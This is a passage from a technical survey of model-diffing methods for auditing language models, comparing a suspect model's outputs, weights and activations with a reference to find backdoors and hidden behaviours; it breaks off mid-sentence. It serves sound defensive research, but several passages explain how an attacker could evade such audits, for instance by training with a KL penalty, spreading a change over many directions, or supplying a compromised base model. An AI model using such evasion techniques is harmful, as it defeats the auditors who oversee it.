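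In other cases the top-ranked continuations did not reveal the hidden behaviour. For one model that deliberately underperforms, they were full of double negatives, a harmless habit that its makers had added as a distraction. Swapping the two models' roles can help with behaviour that consists of avoiding something. The reference then generates the continuations, and the auditor looks for those to which the suspect assigns unusually low probability. For the AuditBench model with a secret loyalty to Russia, several of these mentioned the United States.

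### Describing the differences in plain language

Some providers release no probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens, which will not include a word with a probability of one in ten thousand. The auditor then has to work with the models' text, and can use a language model to read it. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this. Both start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

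In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". In the other method, a third language model reads all the answers, and a network called a sparse autoencoder breaks its activations down into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. This shows which features are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

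A good hypothesis should also hold for new prompts, so Kempf and colleagues tested each one on 500 others. Frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears in either answer. Accuracy $a$ is the share of those cases in which it appears more strongly in the predicted model. Earlier work had combined the two into one score, equivalent to

$$f \cdot (2a - 1).$$

This score doesn't distinguish rare but consistent behaviours from common but inconsistent ones, and that difference matters for audits. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the suspect scores 0.1 and resembles a backdoor. A behaviour that appears on every prompt but points to the suspect only 55% of the time also scores 0.1, although it is close to noise.

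Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both produced the hypothesis that the model gave harmful advice. The plainest version of that hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate. The language model's hypotheses described behaviour in general terms, while the autoencoder's often described details such as particular words or symbols. Only the language model's hypotheses mentioned that the fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

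They also tried KL divergence on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They looked for the points in an answer where the models' predictions differed most, relative to how uncertain both models were, and had each model continue from there. The differences were mostly trivial, such as whether a model put single or double dollar signs around a formula.

Neither of the main methods found the Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user is a woman. Google DeepMind's diffing agent also missed it, as did perplexity differencing, at least among the top 100 continuations. Kempf and colleagues looked into why and found that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to bring the assumption out. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same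 result. Yet the model did show the assumption when they asked it what to wear to a wedding. The answers to the WildChat prompts therefore contained almost nothing for any analysis to find.

### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can miss a rare behaviour, so Google DeepMind's diffing agent writes its own prompts. In each of up to ten rounds, the agent sends prompts to both models, receives up to five answers per prompt from each, and decides what to try next. The team ran the agent 50 times per pair of models, each time with a different starting prompt. For example, the agent found that one Gemini model, when asked for a short story about someone brave in a given profession, always made the hero a man and often named him "Elias Thorne".

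To measure how well the agent works, the team gave one of two identical models a secret instruction, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The set-up inserted the instruction only when another language model confirmed that the prompt met the condition. Identifying the behaviour counted for half the score and identifying the trigger for the other half. In one run the agent received full marks for reporting that the model answers in French when an English prompt is shorter than about 175 characters. In general, it was much better at finding the behaviour than the trigger.

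The reference model helped when the behaviour was subtle. In one test, the altered model reversed its usual indentation of Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent comparing the two models noticed that one indented with four spaces and the other with two, although it missed the connection with animals. An agent that could see only the altered model had no reason to find the indentation odd, and instead reported that the model calls all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby". Across the behaviours and triggers in this test, comparing two models almost always scored higher than examining one.

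The agent also reports things unrelated to the planted behaviour. In one run, the secret instruction was to use British spelling if the prompt contained spelling errors, but the agent reported that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently. None of the 50 starting prompts contained a spelling error, so the agent would have had to think of including one itself.

Chance findings are hard to avoid in a search like this. The agent is told to provide evidence at the 5% significance level, which is reasonable for one hypothesis chosen in advance. But an agent that checks 20 unrelated properties of two identical models has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Testing a hypothesis on new prompts and samples, rather than the ones that suggested it, is much fairer.

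### Whether real hidden behaviour would leave a trace

All these methods work only if the hidden behaviour changes the outputs on the texts that the auditor examines. If the suspect assigned exactly the same probabilities as the reference whenever the trigger was absent, then on ordinary text every logit difference and KL divergence would be zero, and every perplexity ratio would be one. More text would not help unless it happened to contain the trigger.

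Fine-tuned model organisms usually fall well short of such perfect concealment. Training a model to mention whales in one context also makes it a little more likely to mention them in others, because nothing in the training data discourages it. It is unclear how far this holds for the models that auditors worry about. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models come from narrow fine-tuning and may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged in a more diffuse way. The perplexity differencing paper goes further and treats its method's success as partly a criticism of the test models, because a model that reveals its hidden behaviour when it continues three random words is a poor stand-in for one that hides its aims deliberately.

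Current model organisms probably reveal their hidden training more clearly than the hardest real cases would. The experiments with diluted training data suggest that *Diff Mining* can cope with some loss of signal, but a mix of two parts ordinary text to one part text about cake is still very narrow. A commercial model's later training covers thousands of subjects, and a small hidden change would have to compete with all of them for a place on the list. But many real fine-tunes are narrow. An open model that somebody downloads, trains on a few thousand examples with a backdoor and uploads again may show traces just as clear as those in the experiments. For such models, comparing outputs is a first check that takes little compute.

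A more careful attacker could remove much of the trace by training the backdoor with a penalty that keeps the KL divergence from the base model small on ordinary text. Developers often use the same kind of penalty to keep a model close to an earlier one. The suspect's outputs on ordinary text would then stay close to the base model's, but its weights would still have to differ somewhere for it to have a backdoor.

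## Comparing the weights

The methods in the previous section all depend on which texts the auditor chooses. Subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect's requires no text, so the auditor can do it without an example of the trigger. But the result is hard to interpret. For a model with seven billion parameters, the difference is another seven billion numbers, and after a full fine-tune every one of them may be nonzero.

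### The weight difference and its singular directions

For a single weight matrix, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_S - W_R,$$

where $S$ stands for the suspect and $R$ for the reference. If both matrices receive the same activation vector $a$, their outputs differ by $\Delta W a$. (Inside a real network the two inputs also differ slightly, because the earlier layers have changed too.)

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

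$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each part has an input pattern $v_i$ that it responds to, a direction $u_i$ that it writes into the output, and a singular value $\sigma_i$ that gives its strength. All the $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1, the $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The strongest part comes first. A two-by-two example is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.12 & 0.08 \\ 0.15 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix} = 0.24 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} + 0.01 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

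The right-hand side shows that the change has one main effect, although the four numbers on the left look equally important. For the input (4, 3), which lies along the first pattern, the change shifts the output by (0.72, 0.96), a vector of length 1.2. For the input (3, −4), which is just as long, it shifts the output by only (0.04, −0.03), a vector of length 0.05. In the model that mentions whales, an auditor might hope that $v_1$ is a pattern found in prompts about classical music and $u_1$ is a direction that makes "whale" more likely.

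Two numbers describe how concentrated a change is. The first is $\sigma_1^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, here 0.0576/0.0577, or 99.8%. The second is the stable rank, which is the inverse of the first, here 1.002. A matrix with ten equal singular values has a stable rank of 10.

### Why narrow training changes few directions

For one training example, the gradient of the error with respect to a weight matrix is $g a^\top$, where $a$ is the input to the layer and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. After $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the total change is

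$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t a_t^\top.$$

If the input $a$ is the same at every step, this equals $-\eta \left(\sum_t g_t\right) a^\top$, which has a single nonzero singular value however long training lasts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) give this argument in *Watch the Weights* for a model that trains repeatedly on one example. Backdoor training is fairly close to that case, because hundreds of prompts contain the same trigger and call for the same change in behaviour. Their contributions to the weight change add up along a similar direction, while contributions from more varied examples spread over many directions.

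In practice, the change can spread over more directions, because a layer's inputs shift as the earlier layers learn and optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient separately. LoRA limits this spread. With an inner width of 8, $\Delta W$ can't have more than eight nonzero singular values, whatever the training data, so a concentrated change in a LoRA fine-tune is weak evidence that the training was narrow.

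### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan use the singular directions to monitor a model while people are using it. In every layer, they take the difference between the two models' weights for the attention output matrix and for the last matrix of the MLP. Both matrices write into the residual stream, so each $u_i$ is a direction in that stream. They keep the 20 strongest directions for each matrix, or 40 per layer.

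At every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction. It first processes many ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. Suppose the similarity for one direction always stays between −0.08 and 0.11. If a later prompt pushes it to 0.35, the monitor flags the prompt.

A harmless input can also set a new record. The latest of $n$ ordinary inputs has a $1/n$ chance of being the highest on a given direction and the same chance of being the lowest, so the false-positive rate for $t$ directions is at most about $2t/n$. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this is 4%. The measured rates were lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, probably because several directions tend to set records on the same input and because the monitor ignores any excess below 0.01.

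Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how many triggered requests the monitor flagged, first from the prompt alone and then by the end of the model's answer.

| Training | Trigger | From the prompt | By the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | several words together | 100% | 100% |
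| LoRA | any one of several words | 27% | 67% |
| LoRA | the year 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | talk of OpenAI | 97% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | one word | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 93% | 93% |
| Poisoned human feedback | one phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% leaves out the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that row's low detection rates to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. When they repeated the training with three rare trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts and 70% of answers. These rates are higher but still far below those in the other rows, so common words may not fully explain the result.

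The detection rate also depended heavily on the quality of the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan first trained their full fine-tunes on a small public dataset, which left the models somewhat incoherent, and the monitor flagged only 38% to 82% of triggered prompts, depending on the trigger type. With cleaner data, the same method reached the rates in the table, but an attacker's model could resemble either version.

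They also tested checkpoints saved during training. The backdoors began to work around step 250, but in all the models with a single trigger word, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt by step 100. The monitor seems to detect that the model has learned to recognise the trigger, whether or not harmful behaviour follows. It might well also flag a matched control, which is a model trained on the same trigger with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no test of model diffing against such controls before their own.

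### Flagging an input is not the same as scoring a model

The rates in the table are for inputs and do not measure how well the method tells a backdoored model from a clean one. Even a harmless fine-tuned model has strongest singular directions, and an auditor without a triggered prompt would see a low rate of flags from both models. If the trigger appeared in the ordinary conversations, the monitor would widen its ranges to include it. The method therefore suits a company that runs a model for others and can block suspicious requests as they arrive. It helps less with deciding whether to deploy the model.

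*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used the singular directions to score whole models. It evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.57 to 0.66 in four settings with harmful fine-tunes, and 0.46 on backdoored models. The method differed slightly from the original, because the fine-tunes had changed only matrices that prepare the inputs to attention, and none that write into the residual stream. Still, these results don't suggest that the directions alone can tell harmful models from harmless ones.

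An auditor can also try to interpret each direction by reading the inputs that activate it most. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring examples for each direction. Emojis appeared in 26 descriptions for Qwen 2.5 7B and in only one or two for each of the other models. They then gave the models 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used one in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

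Other directions were harder to interpret. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese political ideology, while the others covered subjects such as PowerShell and a Japanese menu. The number of directions for a subject also didn't match its share of the training data. Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples but appeared in no description, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three. An auditor who finds no direction for a subject therefore can't conclude that the fine-tuning didn't cover it. And because the descriptions come from ordinary conversations, a direction for a rare trigger would get a description of something else.

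Even so, the directions affect what the models can do. One model's developers had trained it to forget hazardous biology, which lowered its score on a test of the subject from 63.7 to 31.2. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from the activations as the model ran, and the score rose to 56.2. To recover this much of the score, they had to make the monitor more sensitive, which raised its false-positive rate to 8.5%.

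### Keeping only the strongest direction

An auditor can also use the decomposition to build an altered model and question it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference, calls its version SVD rank truncation. It replaces each $\Delta W$ with its strongest part, so the altered model has the weights

$$W_R + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top.$$

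The idea is that, in an AuditBench model, the strongest part contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts contain the training against confession, so discarding the weaker parts should leave a model that talks more openly. In the study, this worked substantially better than earlier methods for models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but results stayed near the baseline for models that had learned it from example conversations.

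The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes a test of the same technique. Each truncated model received 15 requests to confess, and an agent based on GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 85–98% of cases for models trained on documents and 18–38% for models trained on conversations.

One of the models gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. When asked about its quirks, the version with full weights answered that it sometimes hedges too much on controversial topics. The truncated version answered that it might be too agreeable towards users with certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by presenting different personas.

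These rates can't be compared directly with the 58.0% for the best tool in the original AuditBench tests, because the agent in those tests used a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Even if truncation perfectly undid the training against confession, it would only restore the earlier models, which confessed in 59% of cases when trained on documents and 10.5% when trained on conversations. Results were worst for behaviours that depend on context and good for open ones, such as deferring to the user. This is discouraging for finding backdoors, which depend on context by definition.

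It is also unclear why the technique works when it does. SVD sorts changes by size and makes them perpendicular, and neither rule is based on behaviours. If two behaviours change a matrix about equally, then $\sigma_1 \approx \sigma_2$, and the first direction may be an arbitrary mixture of the two. The post calls the proposed division between behaviour and concealment speculative.

The experimenters also tested the model with 52 false claims about reward models, on which *Diff Mining* had done well. Its changes are less concentrated than those in AuditBench. The agent identified none of the claims when given only the strongest part of each matrix, and three when given the strongest two parts. A third part did not increase the number of claims identified, but the agent began to suspect that reward models were involved. It is therefore worth trying several ranks (the number of parts kept),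 though it is hard to know in advance which will isolate anything useful.

The workshop study compared truncation with adversarial decoding, which is related to logit diff amplification and needs only model outputs. Adversarial decoding performed about as well on AuditBench. It also worked without the base model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. At least on this benchmark, an auditor who cannot get the weights does not seem to lose much.

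### Training a model to describe its own change

Truncation relies on whatever the model can already say about itself. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead train this ability. In their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, a researcher first makes thousands of fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known change $\Delta W_i$. The researcher then trains a single LoRA adapter $BA$ so that the model with the weights

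$$W_R + \Delta W_i + BA$$

answers a question about its own change correctly, for every $i$. To audit a new fine-tune of the same base, the auditor adds the adapter and asks the question. No separate program has to read the millions of numbers in $\Delta W$, because the model that answers already contains them.

In the main test, each fine-tune had a favourite topic that it brought up only after the right trigger. For example, one version of Qwen3-8B mentioned the NBA only when the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432" and further digits. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such fine-tunes, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter. Simply asking the fine-tuned model for its topic scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored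 1.38. The adapter did about as well as guessing from 20 answers given with the trigger present.

The adapter also worked for a type of trigger that wasn't in its training data, an invisible character somewhere in the prompt, with scores of 4.66 and 4.58. It was trained only on rank-one LoRA changes but also worked well on higher ranks. On full fine-tunes, it worked well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B.

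The topic adapter did not transfer to a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories. This adapter scored 4.22 on its own task and 1.22 on the hidden topics, while the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the headlines. Both cross-task scores are close to those from asking the model directly. A suspect model could have learned any number of things, and Goel and colleagues expect that an adapter would need training on a much larger and more varied collection of fine-tunes to describe them. Every model in the topic adapter's training had a hidden topic, so the adapter was never trained to answer that there is none and might invent one for a harmless fine-tune.

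The method failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, and none of the 500 answers, from five models, was right. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries, so the adapters did no better than chance. Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to find. For example, a program can compare a password with a stored hash (a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse). Anyone who reads the program can see what happens when the password is right without learning the password.

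### Classifiers trained on the weights of many models

Teams in TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, built classifiers that estimate from a model's weights whether it has a backdoor. These classifiers are fast because they run no inputs through the suspect model. They do not need its base model, but they need a set of reference models known to be clean or backdoored.

Each training example for this kind of classifier is an entire neural network. The weights of clean networks already differ for many reasons, such as the random seed, the training data and the architecture, and the classifier must learn which differences indicate a backdoor. With few examples, it will learn some that match the labels only by chance. Suppose a researcher has five clean and five backdoored models and computes 1,000 unrelated statistics of their weights. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the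 ten models rank highest on a statistic, and two of them separate the groups perfectly. About eight of the 1,000 statistics would therefore separate the groups by chance. With ten models in each group, this would happen for about one statistic in 90,000. Petrowitsch and colleagues also note that supervised detectors need a large population of labelled models.

The population must also resemble the suspect model. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that worked well in one area, such as image recognition, often failed in another, such as language, and that moving to a new area took the teams significant work. Results for fine-tuned language models also suggest this. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* proposes a score that had an AUROC of 0.232 on backdoored models, so it usually ranked them as less suspicious than harmless ones. Adding examples of backdoors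 as a reference raised the AUROC to 0.721. PEFTGuard, an existing classifier of fine-tuning weights, reached 0.565.

Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the later TrojAI competitions, as models grew. It takes far more computation than a weight classifier. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem for both approaches, because there are so many possible text triggers.

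### When the weight difference is reliable

Comparing weights works best when the auditor knows the exact base model and the fine-tune was narrow. The base matters because a model's full weights also contain everything it learned before the fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor on the singular directions of the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base's. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, it flagged every triggered prompt for two but only 7% for another, at a false-positive rate of nearly 10%. With subtraction, it had flagged at least 98% for all five. Comparing weights works even less well for models with the same architecture that were trained separately, because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary, which makes the difference between their weights meaningless.

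Subtracting a slightly wrong base model can still reveal a strong change. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) studies abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by deleting one direction from its weights. For an abliterated Qwen3 chat model, the first singular direction's share of the weight difference was 1.0 with the true base and 0.77 with the model from before chat training. The audit still detected the edit with the earlier model.

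A backdoor that makes a much smaller change than this can be hidden by the larger changes from legitimate training. Suppose chat training adds 100 directions with singular values above 0.3 to a matrix, and a backdoor adds one with a singular value of 0.24. Even if the backdoor's direction stayed separate from the others, it would rank 101st. Watch the Weights would not include it among its 20 directions, and rank truncation would discard it. The auditor should therefore subtract the latest trusted version of the model. If somebody downloaded a public chat model and fine-tuned it further, subtracting that chat model removes all of the chat training from the difference.

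The audit needs a trustworthy base model. When *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* used an already abliterated model as its base, most of the edit cancelled out, and the audit missed it in both checkpoints tested. An attacker can also train a model to spread its change over many directions. In one model, this training lowered the first direction's share to 0.29, and the model passed the audit although a safety classifier judged its responses to all 20 harmful test prompts unsafe. In six ordinary full fine-tunes of Qwen models, the share stayed high even as the models stopped refusing, so passing the audit in this way took deliberate training against it.

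## Comparing activations

Activations depend on the input, so an auditor who compares them must again choose some text. In return, the auditor can find concepts that the suspect model represents internally without ever writing about them. When the reference is the suspect's own base model, the basic operation is subtraction. Both models read the same text, and at layer $\ell$ and token position $j$ the auditor computes

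$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^S_{\ell,j} - h^R_{\ell,j},$$

where $h$ is the residual stream of the suspect ($S$) or the reference ($R$).

### The Activation Difference Lens

The difference between two models' activations on a single text is hard to interpret because most of it may be specific to that text. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same small vector to every activation, plus a change that varies randomly from text to text. If the auditor averages the difference over 10,000 texts, the random part shrinks by a factor of 100 and the constant vector remains.

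The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) looks for this constant vector. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run both models on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and average the difference between their middle-layer activations separately at each of the first five tokens. They then translate the averages into words with two methods, the logit lens and Patchscope. For Patchscope, the auditor writes a prompt in which each word repeats after an arrow, inserts a scaled copy of the vector at the last token, and records what the model predicts next. The model tends to continue the pattern by repeating whatever the vector stands for. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens, and between 20% and 80% of its top twenty tokens were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning.

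The auditor can also steer the suspect model by adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations as it generates text. If that difference encodes a subject, amplifying it should bring the subject into unrelated answers. The researchers steered a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

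The tests covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had been trained on bad advice that made them more broadly harmful. Another six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and the last was the cat model. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to describe each model's training, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5.

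| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little more than naming the general subject, such as baking. The lens therefore shows the subject of the fine-tuning well, but is much worse at showing what the model learned about it. The agent without ADL results did well on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly disclose the game being played.

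The results did not depend heavily on the exact reference model. For five sets of false facts, the researchers compared the suspect with the model from before chat training instead of the chat model it was made from. The difference then included all of the chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, so the lens seems to pick up narrow training specifically. None of the 33 organisms was a backdoored model with a trigger.

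### Overfitting and ordinary training data

A model trained on cake documents represents baking even in the first few words of a random web page. The lens's developers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can predict them slightly better by representing cake all the time, and there are no other documents in training for which this would make its predictions worse.

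They tested this by removing the vector. With $\bar\delta$ for the average difference, they replaced the suspect's activation with

$$\tilde h = P h^R + (I - P)\, h^S, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\, \bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

One test replaces the component of the suspect model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's and leaves the rest unchanged. If $\bar\delta$ is a product of overfitting, the altered model should get worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The Qwen and Llama models did both. The Gemma model got worse on the fine-tuning documents but did not improve on ordinary text, where swapping the component along unrelated directions hurt its predictions about as much.

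As expected, adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in up to 80,000 passages of web text. Just 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of documents and passages, no agent reached an average grade above 2. The Llama model's trace fell to the baseline with 4,000 passages, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

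Diluting the training data with ordinary data may not make every model harder to read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 versions of two small models to have one of three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then read the activations with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

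This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems. Diluted models did tend to be harder to read with the logit lens, which is closer to the original method, and there were too few steering results to draw a conclusion.

How the model learned the behaviour had a larger effect. The oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it only by imitating such a model's answers. The researchers also added the behaviour to one model's original preference training, the stage in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. The oracles identified it 10.8% of the time in those versions. A behaviour that arises during a developer's normal training probably resembles this last case most closely, so the 91% from the ADL tests is likely too optimistic for it.

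An attacker can also deliberately remove the trace by training with the kind of penalty that hides a backdoor from output comparisons. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that such a penalty easily defeats ADL.

### Describing the difference in sentences

An auditor given a list of words has to work out how they are related. A natural language autoencoder instead describes an activation vector in sentences. It consists of two language models. The first writes the description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

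In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fed differences between activations to the first model, which had been trained only on single activations. They first tested this on word analogies such as king − man + woman. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one.

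Comparing guessing-game models with their originals produced descriptions that revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative token positions came before the user's message. A transformer's activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activations at those positions are the same whatever the user asks. The auditor therefore doesn't need test prompts for these models. On the models trained on bad advice, the method did better than prompting alone but worse than the best existing comparison methods.

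### Crosscoders

ADL reduces a fine-tune to one average vector per position. Averaging nearly erases a change that affects only a few inputs, and it mixes different changes together. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates them by learning a single dictionary of features for both models.

For an input $x$, the crosscoder gives each feature $j$ a strength $f_j(x) \ge 0$, which is zero for most features. Both models share this strength, but each has its own direction for the feature, $d_j^S$ or $d_j^R$. The crosscoder reconstructs the activations as

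$$\hat h^S = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^S + b^S, \qquad \hat h^R = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^R + b^R,$$

with constant offsets $b^S$ and $b^R$. In the original version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^S - \hat h^S\|^2 + \|h^R - \hat h^R\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^S\| + \|d_j^R\|\right).$$

The first two terms measure the reconstruction error. The last is a sparsity penalty. Each active feature adds to it in proportion to the feature's strength and the lengths of its two vectors. This trains the crosscoder to reconstruct each activation from only a few features.

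A feature that both models use needs a long vector in each. A feature that only the suspect uses needs no vector in the reference, so the penalty should shrink that one to nothing. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^S\|}{\|d_j^S\| + \|d_j^R\|}.$$

| Length in suspect | Length in reference | $R_j$ | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | shared |
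| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | unclear |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.91 | suspect only |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 | reference only |

The cut-offs are conventions, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use a slightly different formula in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Under this formula, a feature belongs to one model if its vector in the other model is less than about a fifth as long, and it is shared if the shorter vector is at least four fifths as long as the longer one. But *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models with different designs and found no clear separation between shared features and features exclusive to either model.

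### Shared features that look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can distort the lengths it is supposed to reveal. Suppose that a feature, when active, adds a vector of length 1.0 to the suspect's activation and one of length 0.2 to the reference's, in the same direction. Take $f_j = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The crosscoder then chooses the lengths $s$ and $r$ that minimise

$$(1.0 - s)^2 + (0.2 - r)^2 + 0.4\,(s + r).$$

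The solution is $s = 0.8$ and $r = 0$, so the relative norm is 1 even though the reference uses the feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The auditor can't distinguish this case from one where the reference lacks the feature altogether, because both give the same two lengths.

Minder and colleagues describe a second artefact, latent decoupling. The penalty is the same for one feature with a vector in both models as for two features of equal strength with one vector each. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into a suspect-only feature and one or more features for the reference model. They found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

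Their test for both problems, latent scaling, asks how well the suspect's version of a feature explains the reference's activations. For each model $M$, the auditor finds the multiple

$$\beta_j^M = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\| \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^S - h^M(x) \right\|^2$$

and computes $\nu_j = \beta_j^R / \beta_j^S$. A value near 0 means that the feature is specific to the suspect, and a value near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the example above, $\nu_j$ is 0.2, which correctly recovers the ratio of the original lengths. Repeating the fit on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error shows which of the two artefacts occurred.

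Minder and colleagues also recommend BatchTopK, a different kind of sparsity that avoids most of the problem. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs and doesn't directly penalize vector lengths, so it doesn't push short but useful vectors to zero.

They compared the two versions of the crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat model. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the latent scaling test. Most of the exclusive features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Several were easy to interpret, such as one that responds when the user states something false and several for different reasons to refuse a request. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's exclusive features were active mainly on the template tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. This fits the finding of Blasi Núñez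 and colleagues that the tokens before the user's message are the most informative.

To measure how much of the behaviour these features account for, Minder and colleagues added sets of them to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They used the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Adding the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence between the two models near the start of an answer, and adding the other half closed 6%. The complete dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole answers. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it reconstructed, and an auditor who reads only the features would miss what the crosscoder left out.

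Minder and colleagues mention another limitation that could be serious for backdoors. A crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active on different inputs. A base model probably already has features for classical music and for whales, so a fine-tune that plants the whale backdoor may only need to connect them. Both features would then still look shared.

### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tunes

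Standard crosscoders also tend to miss small changes. Each input can activate only a limited number of features, and the crosscoder lowers its loss most by spending them on things that occur often in both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards it for predicting the difference between the models:

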